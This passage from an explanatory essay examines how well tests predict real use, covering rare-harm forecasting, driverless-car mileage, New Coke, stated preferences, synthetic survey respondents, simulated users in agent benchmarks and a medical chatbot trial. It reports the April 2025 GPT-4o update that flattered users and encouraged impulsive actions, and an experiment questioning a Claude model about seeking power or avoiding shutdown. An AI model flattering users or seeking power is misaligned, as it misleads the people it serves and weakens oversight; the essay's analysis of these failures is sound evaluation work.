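4. Draw a straight line through these points and extend it to the number of requests expected in deployment.

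The conversion in the third step comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the points for the highest values lie close to a straight line.

For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a 1 in 10^8 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10^6 chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the straight line continues, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests. It is 4.5 for the worst request in 10,000 and about 3.4 for the worst in 100,000, a chance of about 1 in 2,400. The worst request in a million would produce the harmful answer about once in 340 attempts, compared with once in a million attempts for the worst of the first 1,000.

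Many small risks can also add up. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method with computer-generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their sample sizes and models, 72% of the forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Most of those probabilities were so small that even an error of this size changed the absolute risk very little.

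A forecast that is too low is the more dangerous mistake, because it may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, while a simpler method did so 72% of the time. The simpler method fitted a bell curve to all the converted scores instead of a line to the top ten, so it gave most weight to ordinary requests, which provide little information about the extreme ones.

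In a second experiment, the researchers gave a Claude model up to 100,000 descriptions of its role and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice, made from a small sample of the descriptions, were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points for questions where no description in the sample had made the bad choice the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast. The model's answers may also differ from what it does when it can act.

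The straight line is an assumption about untested requests. With only ten points, a different sample might have given a different slope. Jones and colleagues extended the line to at most about 1,000 times the sample size, whereas popular chatbots receive billions of requests. The researchers also drew the small and large samples from the same source, but real attackers change their requests after a refusal and ordinary users find new purposes for a model, so both could make requests that the line doesn't cover. Replaying past conversations with a new model makes the test requests more realistic but cannot include requests that people have yet to invent.

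### Counting miles in driverless cars

The rule of three also explains why it is so hard to prove that a driverless car is safe before selling rides in it. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, worked out how far such cars would have to drive. American traffic killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, they would have to drive

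3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not settle the question before release and that developers would need other methods as well.

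Companies instead released the cars gradually and accumulated the miles in real use. By the end of September 2025, cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They were adding about 10 million miles a month. At that rate, they would reach 275 million around the end of 2026.

But the record includes two deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco crashed into vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another vehicle hit him. Neither crash suggests that the Waymo drove badly, but the national figure of 1.09 includes deaths regardless of blame, so a fair comparison has to include these two. The upper limit then becomes 6.3/n instead of 3/n, and the cars would need to reach about 580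 million miles without another death to meet Kalra and Paddock's standard.

Less severe crashes are more common, so researchers can measure differences in their rates sooner. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles driven by its cars, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%, so Waymo's cars clearly had an advantage, but of uncertain size. Outside researchers have less access to the company's data, although American companies must report many driverless-car crashes to the government.

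Using human crash rates from the same cities was important because the national average includes rural highways and icy roads, where Waymo's cars rarely drove. For the same reason, the results do not necessarily apply to a snowy city. The software also changes, so miles driven by an old version are evidence about a new one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

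## Focus groups, taste tests and preference ratings

A company that wants to know whether people will buy a new drink usually has to ask them. One way is a *focus group*, in which a moderator leads a discussion among perhaps six to ten people about a product, an advertisement or an idea. The sociologist Robert Merton and his colleagues developed the interview method behind it in the 1940s to study reactions to radio programmes and wartime propaganda. Merton later stressed that such interviews produce hypotheses, which researchers must then test on larger samples. Calder, in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, also treats the focus group as a qualitative technique. Researchers can learn from a focus group that some parents find a bottle hard to open, but not how many.

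Companies that use focus groups to predict sales run into several problems. Members can say "I'd buy that" without spending any money. They handle the product for a few minutes, while a customer may use it for years. The moderator may also ask which of two phones looks better, when customers will actually be deciding whether to replace a phone that still works.

Members influence one another too, which makes a group less informative than its size suggests. If any two members' answers have a correlation of ρ, the average opinion in a group of n people is as reliable as the average from

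n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

people interviewed separately. For eight members and a ρ of 0.5, that is 1.8 people. Ten such groups involve 80 people but are worth only about 18 separate interviews.

### New Coke

By 1985 Coca-Cola's lead over Pepsi, its main competitor, had been shrinking for 15 years, and Pepsi was advertising taste tests in which people preferred its cola. Coca-Cola developed a sweeter formula. According to *New Coke*, the company's history of the episode, consumers preferred the new formula in taste tests with nearly 200,000 people. In blind tests it led the old formula by as much as 10 to 20 percentage points. Chance can't explain such a lead, since even a test with 10,000 people would measure a preference to within about one point.

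The company announced the change on April 23 and stopped making the old formula. By June its consumer hotline was receiving 1,500 calls a day, up from 400 before the change. On July 11, Coca-Cola brought the old formula back as Coca-Cola Classic.

Sip-sized samples don't explain the failure of New Coke in 1985 well, though the explanation is popular. *Asking the wrong questions* (2010), a post on a market research blog, argues that tasters took only sips, and that a drink can be pleasant for a sip but too sweet for a whole can. This may be true of sweet drinks, but Coca-Cola had also sent two cases of the new drink, in ordinary Coke bottles, to each of 200 households that drank a lot of soft drinks. And some people began filling their basements with the old Coke as soon as the company announced the change, before they could have grown tired of the new one.

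The timing better fits the explanation in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Whatever happened to ...?' New Coke*, which attributes the uproar to the disappearance of the old formula. Tasters who picked the new drink did not expect to lose the old one as a result. The home test had the same weakness, because the company told the households only that the drink was "processed differently". Both tests measured people's reactions to the taste but not to the replacement of the old drink, which customers faced in April. More tasters or larger cups would not have closed this requirement gap.

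Coca-Cola says the tests missed the bond people felt with the original drink. This explanation flatters the company, although the hoarding supports it. The withdrawal of the original formula can't fully explain the failure, because the new one eventually disappeared from American shops even though customers could again choose between the two. But by then the new formula was famous as a blunder, so its later sales are poor evidence about its taste.

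The focus groups had given some warning, but Coca-Cola discounted them because members tended to go along with whoever opposed the change. In 1992 the marketing researcher Robert Schindler argued that this influence was useful information, because opponents would sway people in public the same way. If one person in ten strongly objects to a change, a survey will show a 10% minority, but 57% of eight-person groups will include at least one such person (1 − 0.9⁸). Group discussions can therefore help researchers find out which opinions spread, even if they are a poor way to measure how many people hold them.

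### What people say they would pay

Coca-Cola's tasters didn't have to pay for the drink they chose. Economists compare what people say they would pay for something with what people pay when the money is real. If the stated amount is higher, they call the difference *hypothetical bias*.

In 2005 James Murphy and three colleagues combined 83 such comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35, well below the factor of two or three that many people assumed. But a few ratios were very large, and such outliers raise the average much more than the median. For example, ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 8 have a median of 1.35 but an average of 2.6. In a later analysis of 462 results from 87 studies, stated values were about twice actual values. Both analyses include public goods, such as wetland protection. In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet had found a larger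 bias for public goods than for private ones.

The bias is smaller for things people buy in shops. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 115 results from 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by about 21% on average. They also compared asking people directly for the highest price they would pay with an indirect method, in which people choose among products at different prices and researchers calculate from those choices what each feature is worth to them. The indirect method overestimated real values by 10 percentage points more than direct questions did, according to Marketing Center's *Quick but not dirty*, a summary from Schmidt's institute. Many market researchers nevertheless prefer the indirect method because it resembles shopping.

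Murphy, Allen and colleagues had found that asking people to choose reduced the bias, but warned that they had too few studies to separate the method's effect from that of other differences. For consumer goods, the newer result is the better guide.

Dividing every stated price by an average ratio is risky because the ratio varies widely. If people say they would pay $10, they would actually pay $7.40 at a ratio of 1.35 but $3.33 at a ratio of 3. Researchers therefore try to get more realistic answers in the first place. In a meta-analysis by Jerrod Penn and Wuyang Hu, reported in Quality Assurance Magazine, stressing to respondents that their honest answers mattered reduced the difference between hypothetical and real spending by 95%. Penn and Hu also found support for *cheap talk*, a warning that people tend to overstate what they would pay, although some earlier studies had cast doubt on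 its effectiveness.

Another remedy is to ask people how sure they are. Suppose 40 out of 100 people say they would pay $10, and 25 of them rate their certainty at 8 out of 10 or higher. If 24 people actually pay, counting only the confident answers gives almost the right result. *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* notes that researchers can adjust the cut-off, which cheap talk does not allow, but that the method's success may also depend on how they design the question. They also need some real purchases to learn which cut-off works.

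Stated preferences are still useful, because a survey, like a simulator, can rank options correctly even when it gets their levels wrong. In 2007 Vicki Morwitz, Joel Steckel and Alok Gupta combined many studies and found that purchase intentions predicted purchases better for existing products than for new ones, and better over short periods than long ones. Elections are a favourable case, because voters choose soon after the poll and from the same names. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that polling averages in 14 US Senate races missed the margin between the two parties by 6.4 percentage points, or about 3.2 points for each candidate's share. These figures are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight.

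### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A user who gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up is also stating a preference after a short exposure and without giving anything up. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's tests.

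OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

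Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has a weight of 1 − w, the flattering reply gets the higher total once w exceeds one third. Three changes that each add 0.12 to w would pass if the company tested them separately, but together they would raise w from zero to 0.36, and the flattering reply would score higher.

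Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the users' approval, and later called this "the wrong call".

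The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about it, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

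The A/B test closely resembled real use, since real users were having real conversations. The problem was mostly what OpenAI measured. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A person may enjoy hearing that quitting a job is a brave idea, rate the response well, and regret the advice a month later. Training on the ratings made this worse than an ordinary survey error, because it pushed the model towards whatever users approved of.

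OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality, deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes address what went wrong in this case, but OpenAI gave no figures for the A/B test and did not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so it remains unclear how often a company should overrule its metrics.

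### Language models as survey respondents

Some researchers now replace the people in a survey with language models. In *silicon sampling*, a model answers as a person with given traits, such as age, sex and income. A *digital twin* receives far more information about one real person, such as their answers to hundreds of earlier questions, and predicts how that person would answer new ones. Both only answer questions, unlike the models that play customers in tests of AI agents.

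*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal et al., 2025) reports one of the most favourable results. It used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy new personal care products. Models that had to give a number usually chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. The researchers therefore let the models describe their intention in words, and a program compared each description with a reference statement for each rating. This raised the similarity between the distributions of GPT-4o's and people's ratings from 0.26 to 0.88, out of a maximum of 1.

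The correlation between GPT-4o's average ratings for the products and the human averages also reached 90% of the highest level the researchers could expect. They estimated this ceiling by splitting each survey's respondents into two halves and measuring the correlation between the halves. If that correlation were 0.7, a score of 90% would mean a correlation of 0.63, not 0.9.

Maier and colleagues, who work for the consultancy PyMC Labs and for Colgate-Palmolive, compared the model with what people said they would buy, so the study can't show whether the model predicts sales. A model that copied human answers perfectly would also copy their hypothetical bias. Less accurate models can err in the other direction, by understating what people would pay. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes a laptop study in which GPT-3.5 valued storage and memory at 64% to 90% of what people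 did. If those people overstated what they would pay by 21%, a model at 83% of their figure would have matched real spending, but only because the two errors cancelled out.

### Averages and individuals

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the largest public test of digital twins, found much less evidence in their favor. In the test, 1,784 people who had earlier answered more than 500 questions took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and their twins answered the same questions. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833.

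| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving each twin more than 500 of a person's answers made it barely more accurate than a model that had no information about that person. The answers helped more with telling people apart, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.197. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views, and they tended to answer factual questions correctly when real people got them wrong.

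Earlier results had seemed much better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reviews twins built from two-hour interviews, which scored 0.83 on a long-running American social survey, while models given only demographic facts scored 0.74. Each score is the model's accuracy divided by how consistently the person repeated the same answers two weeks later. Models may also score higher on familiar surveys because the results can appear in their training data. Peng and colleagues found that twins strongly preferred whichever option was already selected, known as the *default effect*, in a classic experiment but not in a new one.

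A model can also score well by learning only each item's average rating. If people rate chocolate at 80 out of 100 on average and liquorice at 30, a model that predicts 80 and 30 for everyone will be fairly close for most people. It will still be useless to a company that wants to know who likes liquorice.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) measured separately how well language models predict the average answer to a question and how well they predict individuals' differences from that average. Using the answers from Peng and colleagues' experiment, it found a correlation of 0.774 between the models' average answer to each question and the human average. But across four datasets, the models explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in how individuals differed from the average. In all four, predicting the human average for everyone was more accurate than using the language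 model. A company that uses a model to avoid a survey doesn't have that average, so the comparison shows how poorly the models predict individuals' answers, not that a cheaper alternative exists.

Most of what the models missed was consistent over time. In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in how they differed from the average persisted. Most of this lasting variation was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than other people do but dislikes coriander. A person's own earlier answers captured 58% of it, and the model captured about 10%. Two models further trained on human answers captured even less.

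A synthetic sample can also match the human average on every question while combining the answers in impossible ways. If half of all people are vegetarians and the other half often buy steak, a sample could match both figures and still be full of vegetarians who buy steak. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how far each real respondent's full set of answers was from the nearest synthetic one. Under their main settings, all six models did worse than a program that drew each answer independently from the human results. This matters to market researchers who want to group customers by taste.

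Even the averages are often unreliable. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the twins' average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. Asking eight randomly chosen people would have been about as accurate, because the average of n people's answers has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations, which is about 0.35 when n is eight. Adding more twins would not have helped, because they share the same error.

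Opinion pollsters have reported mixed results. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 members of its survey panel from autumn 2025 and used the interviews to build AI respondents. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* (Marlar and Ritter) reports that the overall results were close enough to human answers to justify more research, particularly on topics the interviews had covered. Gallup will not use the method for its published estimates, but thinks it could help test questions before a real survey. The Pew Research Center was more negative. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), reports that they exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions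 look almost universal.

A model's errors about subgroups can cancel out in the overall figure. If it overstates support for a policy by 10 points among men and understates it by 10 points among women, its overall figure may be exactly right. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an early test in which the overall figures for common political questions were within four points of the truth, while the errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Accuracy also depends on the subject. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Companies and pollsters have the most reason to ask questions of this second kind, because nobody knows the answers yet.

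Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in these results. But its comparison of the 2026 Senate races judged accuracy against actual votes, which neither side could influence by its choice of survey. The synthetic data missed the margin by 8.3 points and the polling averages missed it by 6.4. With only 14 races, that difference is too small to show which method would do better next time.

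## Simulated users and real ones

A *simulated user* is a language model that plays a person, such as a customer or patient, in conversation with the AI system being tested. Unlike a synthetic survey respondent, which only has to answer questions, a simulated user affects what the system does next. Developers use simulated users because tests with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly.

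### How τ-bench works

A customer service agent is a language model that can look up and change a company's records. To test such agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a fictional online shop with 115 tasks and a fictional airline with 50. Each task runs like this:

1. A language model receives an instruction that describes who the customer is and what they want. The agent can't see it.
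2. The simulated customer writes to the agent, which has the company's policy in writing.
3. The agent asks questions and uses software tools, for example to find an order or issue a refund.
4. When the customer ends the conversation, a program checks whether the database is in the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages contain any figures the customer needed. The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

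In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, and the customer prefers whichever saves more money. The agent has to tell the customer both amounts, $54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange, then process the return and change nothing else.

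Yao and colleagues reworded each instruction until only one outcome was possible, so that a program could score the results without human judges. They acknowledge that a score of 1 may not mean the agent succeeded. An agent that returns the bottle without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but can still score 1, because the database ends up the same.

They also measured *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. In 2024 GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so the agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. But the attempts at a task differ only because the agent and the simulated customer, both language models, choose their words partly at random. Eight real customers would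 probably vary more than one language model playing the same customer eight times.

Later benchmarks still use simulated customers. In τ²-bench, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, the customer can use tools too, as a caller to technical support might. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers a range of service industries and also uses a language model as the customer.

### The same tasks with people

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues kept τ-bench's tasks, tools and scoring but recruited 451 people to play the customers. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as simulated users.

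The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one, a transfer gap of 14 points. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to the simulators' cooperative behaviour. When the agent asked one participant for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, the participant wrote only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight. People also got annoyed and repeated themselves when the agent made a mistake, whereas simulators tended to apologise or suggest something else.

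The researchers combined such differences into the *User-Sim Index*, which runs from 0 to 100. For each habit they compared the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's did, which gives a similarity of about 7. Polite words appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's, for a similarity of 48. Averages of these figures make up four of the index's six parts.

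Another part depends on the *calibration error*. The researchers sorted the tasks into bands by difficulty and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of tasks in band) × |success with simulator − success with people|

The last part compares how people and models rated the same conversations. The index is the unweighted average of all six parts. Zhou and colleagues also compared groups of participants with one another to find out what score a simulator could reasonably reach.

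| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style, such as length and politeness | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| How much information the customer gives, and when | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Questions, doubt and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Success rates (100 minus the calibration error in points) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
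| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, well below the 92.7 for people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote much less like a person, yet it predicted the agent's success rates as well as a second group of people would have. A developer who only wants to forecast success should therefore look at the calibration error instead of the whole index. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 and the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

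Cooperative customers may make the test easier, but the study didn't isolate that cause. In a small experiment on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Its politeness moved closer to the human level, but the share of its messages expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Four models that other teams had trained specifically to imitate people gave success rates below the human figure. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models' trouble following the instructions for the role; one model sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

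The participants' opinions also raise doubts about the scoring rule. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. So the participants and the rule disagreed about nearly half of the conversations, although each counted roughly two thirds as successes. The participants weren't correct in every case, since a person may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong item. But the rule also gives 0 to an outcome that satisfies the customer if it differs from the one in the script. Having a language model rate the conversations instead didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 rated how human the agent seemed 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with only three steps.

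### Errors that cancel out

The choice of simulator can change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. If two developers test their agents with different simulators, a nine-point difference in scores may therefore be due entirely to the simulators.

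Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. The simulated success rate on these tasks was therefore 50%. They then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the same tasks. The success rate with American participants was 45.2%, so the simulation looks too optimistic by less than five percentage points.

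The calibration error, however, was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%. These opposite errors largely cancelled out in the average, so the overall figure was nearly right, but a developer who used the simulated results to decide which tasks to hand over to the agent would have made poor choices.

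Some of the error on the hardest tasks is a selection effect. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing all five runs (0.8⁵), so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked. The size of the error at any one level is also uncertain because each level has three tasks.

Averaging also obscured differences between groups of people. Among the Americans, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of the white participants who mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The transfer gap from the simulated 50% was about −1 point for the first group and 11 points for the second, and the calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people.

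The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. They recruited participants by race and dialect together, so the study can't show that dialect itself caused the difference. Success rates for young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

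To give the simulated customer an identity, the researchers added a typical first name and a large city to the instructions. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 points for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was responsible. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. The customer alone was responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people, for example through misunderstandings or by following only part of the instructions.

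Those figures point to a weakness in both studies. The participants were playing a role, and one who overlooks a line of the instructions can cause a failure that a real customer, who knows what they want, would not. Real customers may also be more or less patient when their own money is at stake. The human success rates are better evidence than the simulated ones, but they are still only a proxy for success with real customers. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen out participants who played the role badly, and in a check on 51 conversations it wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. If it tended to reject participants who behaved unusually, those who remained would look more alike than real customers are.

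### Medical advice from a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. It tested whether people could understand a chatbot's advice well enough to act on it. Each participant read one or two of ten short scenarios about an illness at home, chose what care the patient needed on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be responsible. Doctors had settled the right answers beforehand.

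The researchers assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models and repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
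| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used the models chose the right care no more often than the control group did. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a condition correctly.

Information was lost in both directions between the people and the models. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details, and only seven of those 16 people added any of them later. The models were also sensitive to wording. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care and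 the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

People often left a relevant condition out of their answer even when the model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. People listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Their shorter lists also lowered their score, because one correct condition was enough for a correct answer.

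The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, and people named one in about half as many. If a better model mentioned one in 95% of conversations but people's choices stayed as poor, they would still name a relevant condition less than half the time. Success depends on the person and the model together, so testing the model alone measures only part of it. An assistant that asks better questions, or gives one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities, could therefore help people more than one with greater medical knowledge.

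The simulated patients' scores were closer to people's than the model's own score was, at least for naming conditions. But they were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. In choosing care, the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, whereas people's answers varied. For each model, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating people's scores to the simulated patients' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, people did too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing care and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but even the upper ends of their margins of error were well below 1.

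The participants received £2.25 each and weren't ill. A real patient may be too frightened to describe the symptoms well, but can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, such as whether it hurts to press on a spot. So the trial could have made the models look better or worse than they would in real use. The scenarios mostly covered common conditions, for which a web search works fairly well.

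### Newer models and trained users

The trial ended in October 2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of it with newer models. The closest studies each change something besides the model.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged how urgently patients needed care. The models were right 63.6% of the time in an exam-style format and 70.1% of the time when the same kind of case was written as an ordinary message from a patient. But no patients took part, so the study could not show whether real users would leave out details, as Bean and colleagues' participants had.

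*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical tests of LLMs skip history-taking because they begin with a finished description of the case. Patients begin with a vague worry, and doctors take a history to clarify it. The paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 cases.

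Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors watching never had to stop a conversation for any of the safety reasons set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. Using real patients removes the problem of role-playing, but the study had no comparison group and took place at a single hospital.

Users with medical training can benefit much more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students, in which those with a language model put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students probably knew better than Bean and colleagues' participants which details to give the model and which of its suggestions to believe. The cases may also have left more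 room for a model to help. None of the students without one got the diagnosis right in a case of a rare blood vessel disease.

Training doesn't remove the risk. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gave 46 doctors a model whose answers to some questions were deliberately left wrong. The model made the doctors more accurate overall, but it also led some of them to accept wrong answers. Bean and colleagues' participants, by contrast, often passed over correct answers.

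Developers still use simulated patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) evaluates tools that advise patients how urgently they need care. GPT-5.2 ran one of the tools, played its patients and served as an automatic judge, although people also rated the results for 40 cases. If the same model fills all three roles, the simulated patient may phrase things in ways that suit the tool, and the judge may miss the tool's mistakes.

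### Choosing between agents

Neither τ-bench study tested whether agents rank in the same order with simulated users as with people, because each gave its participants only one agent. There is reason to doubt that they do. Suppose agent A asks for missing details and agent B doesn't. With simulated customers who provide everything at once, both might succeed 75% of the time. With people who leave things out, A might still manage 70% while B falls to 50%. The simulation would show no benefit from asking for missing details, the skill that matters most in use, and a developer who trained agents against it would have no reason to improve that skill.

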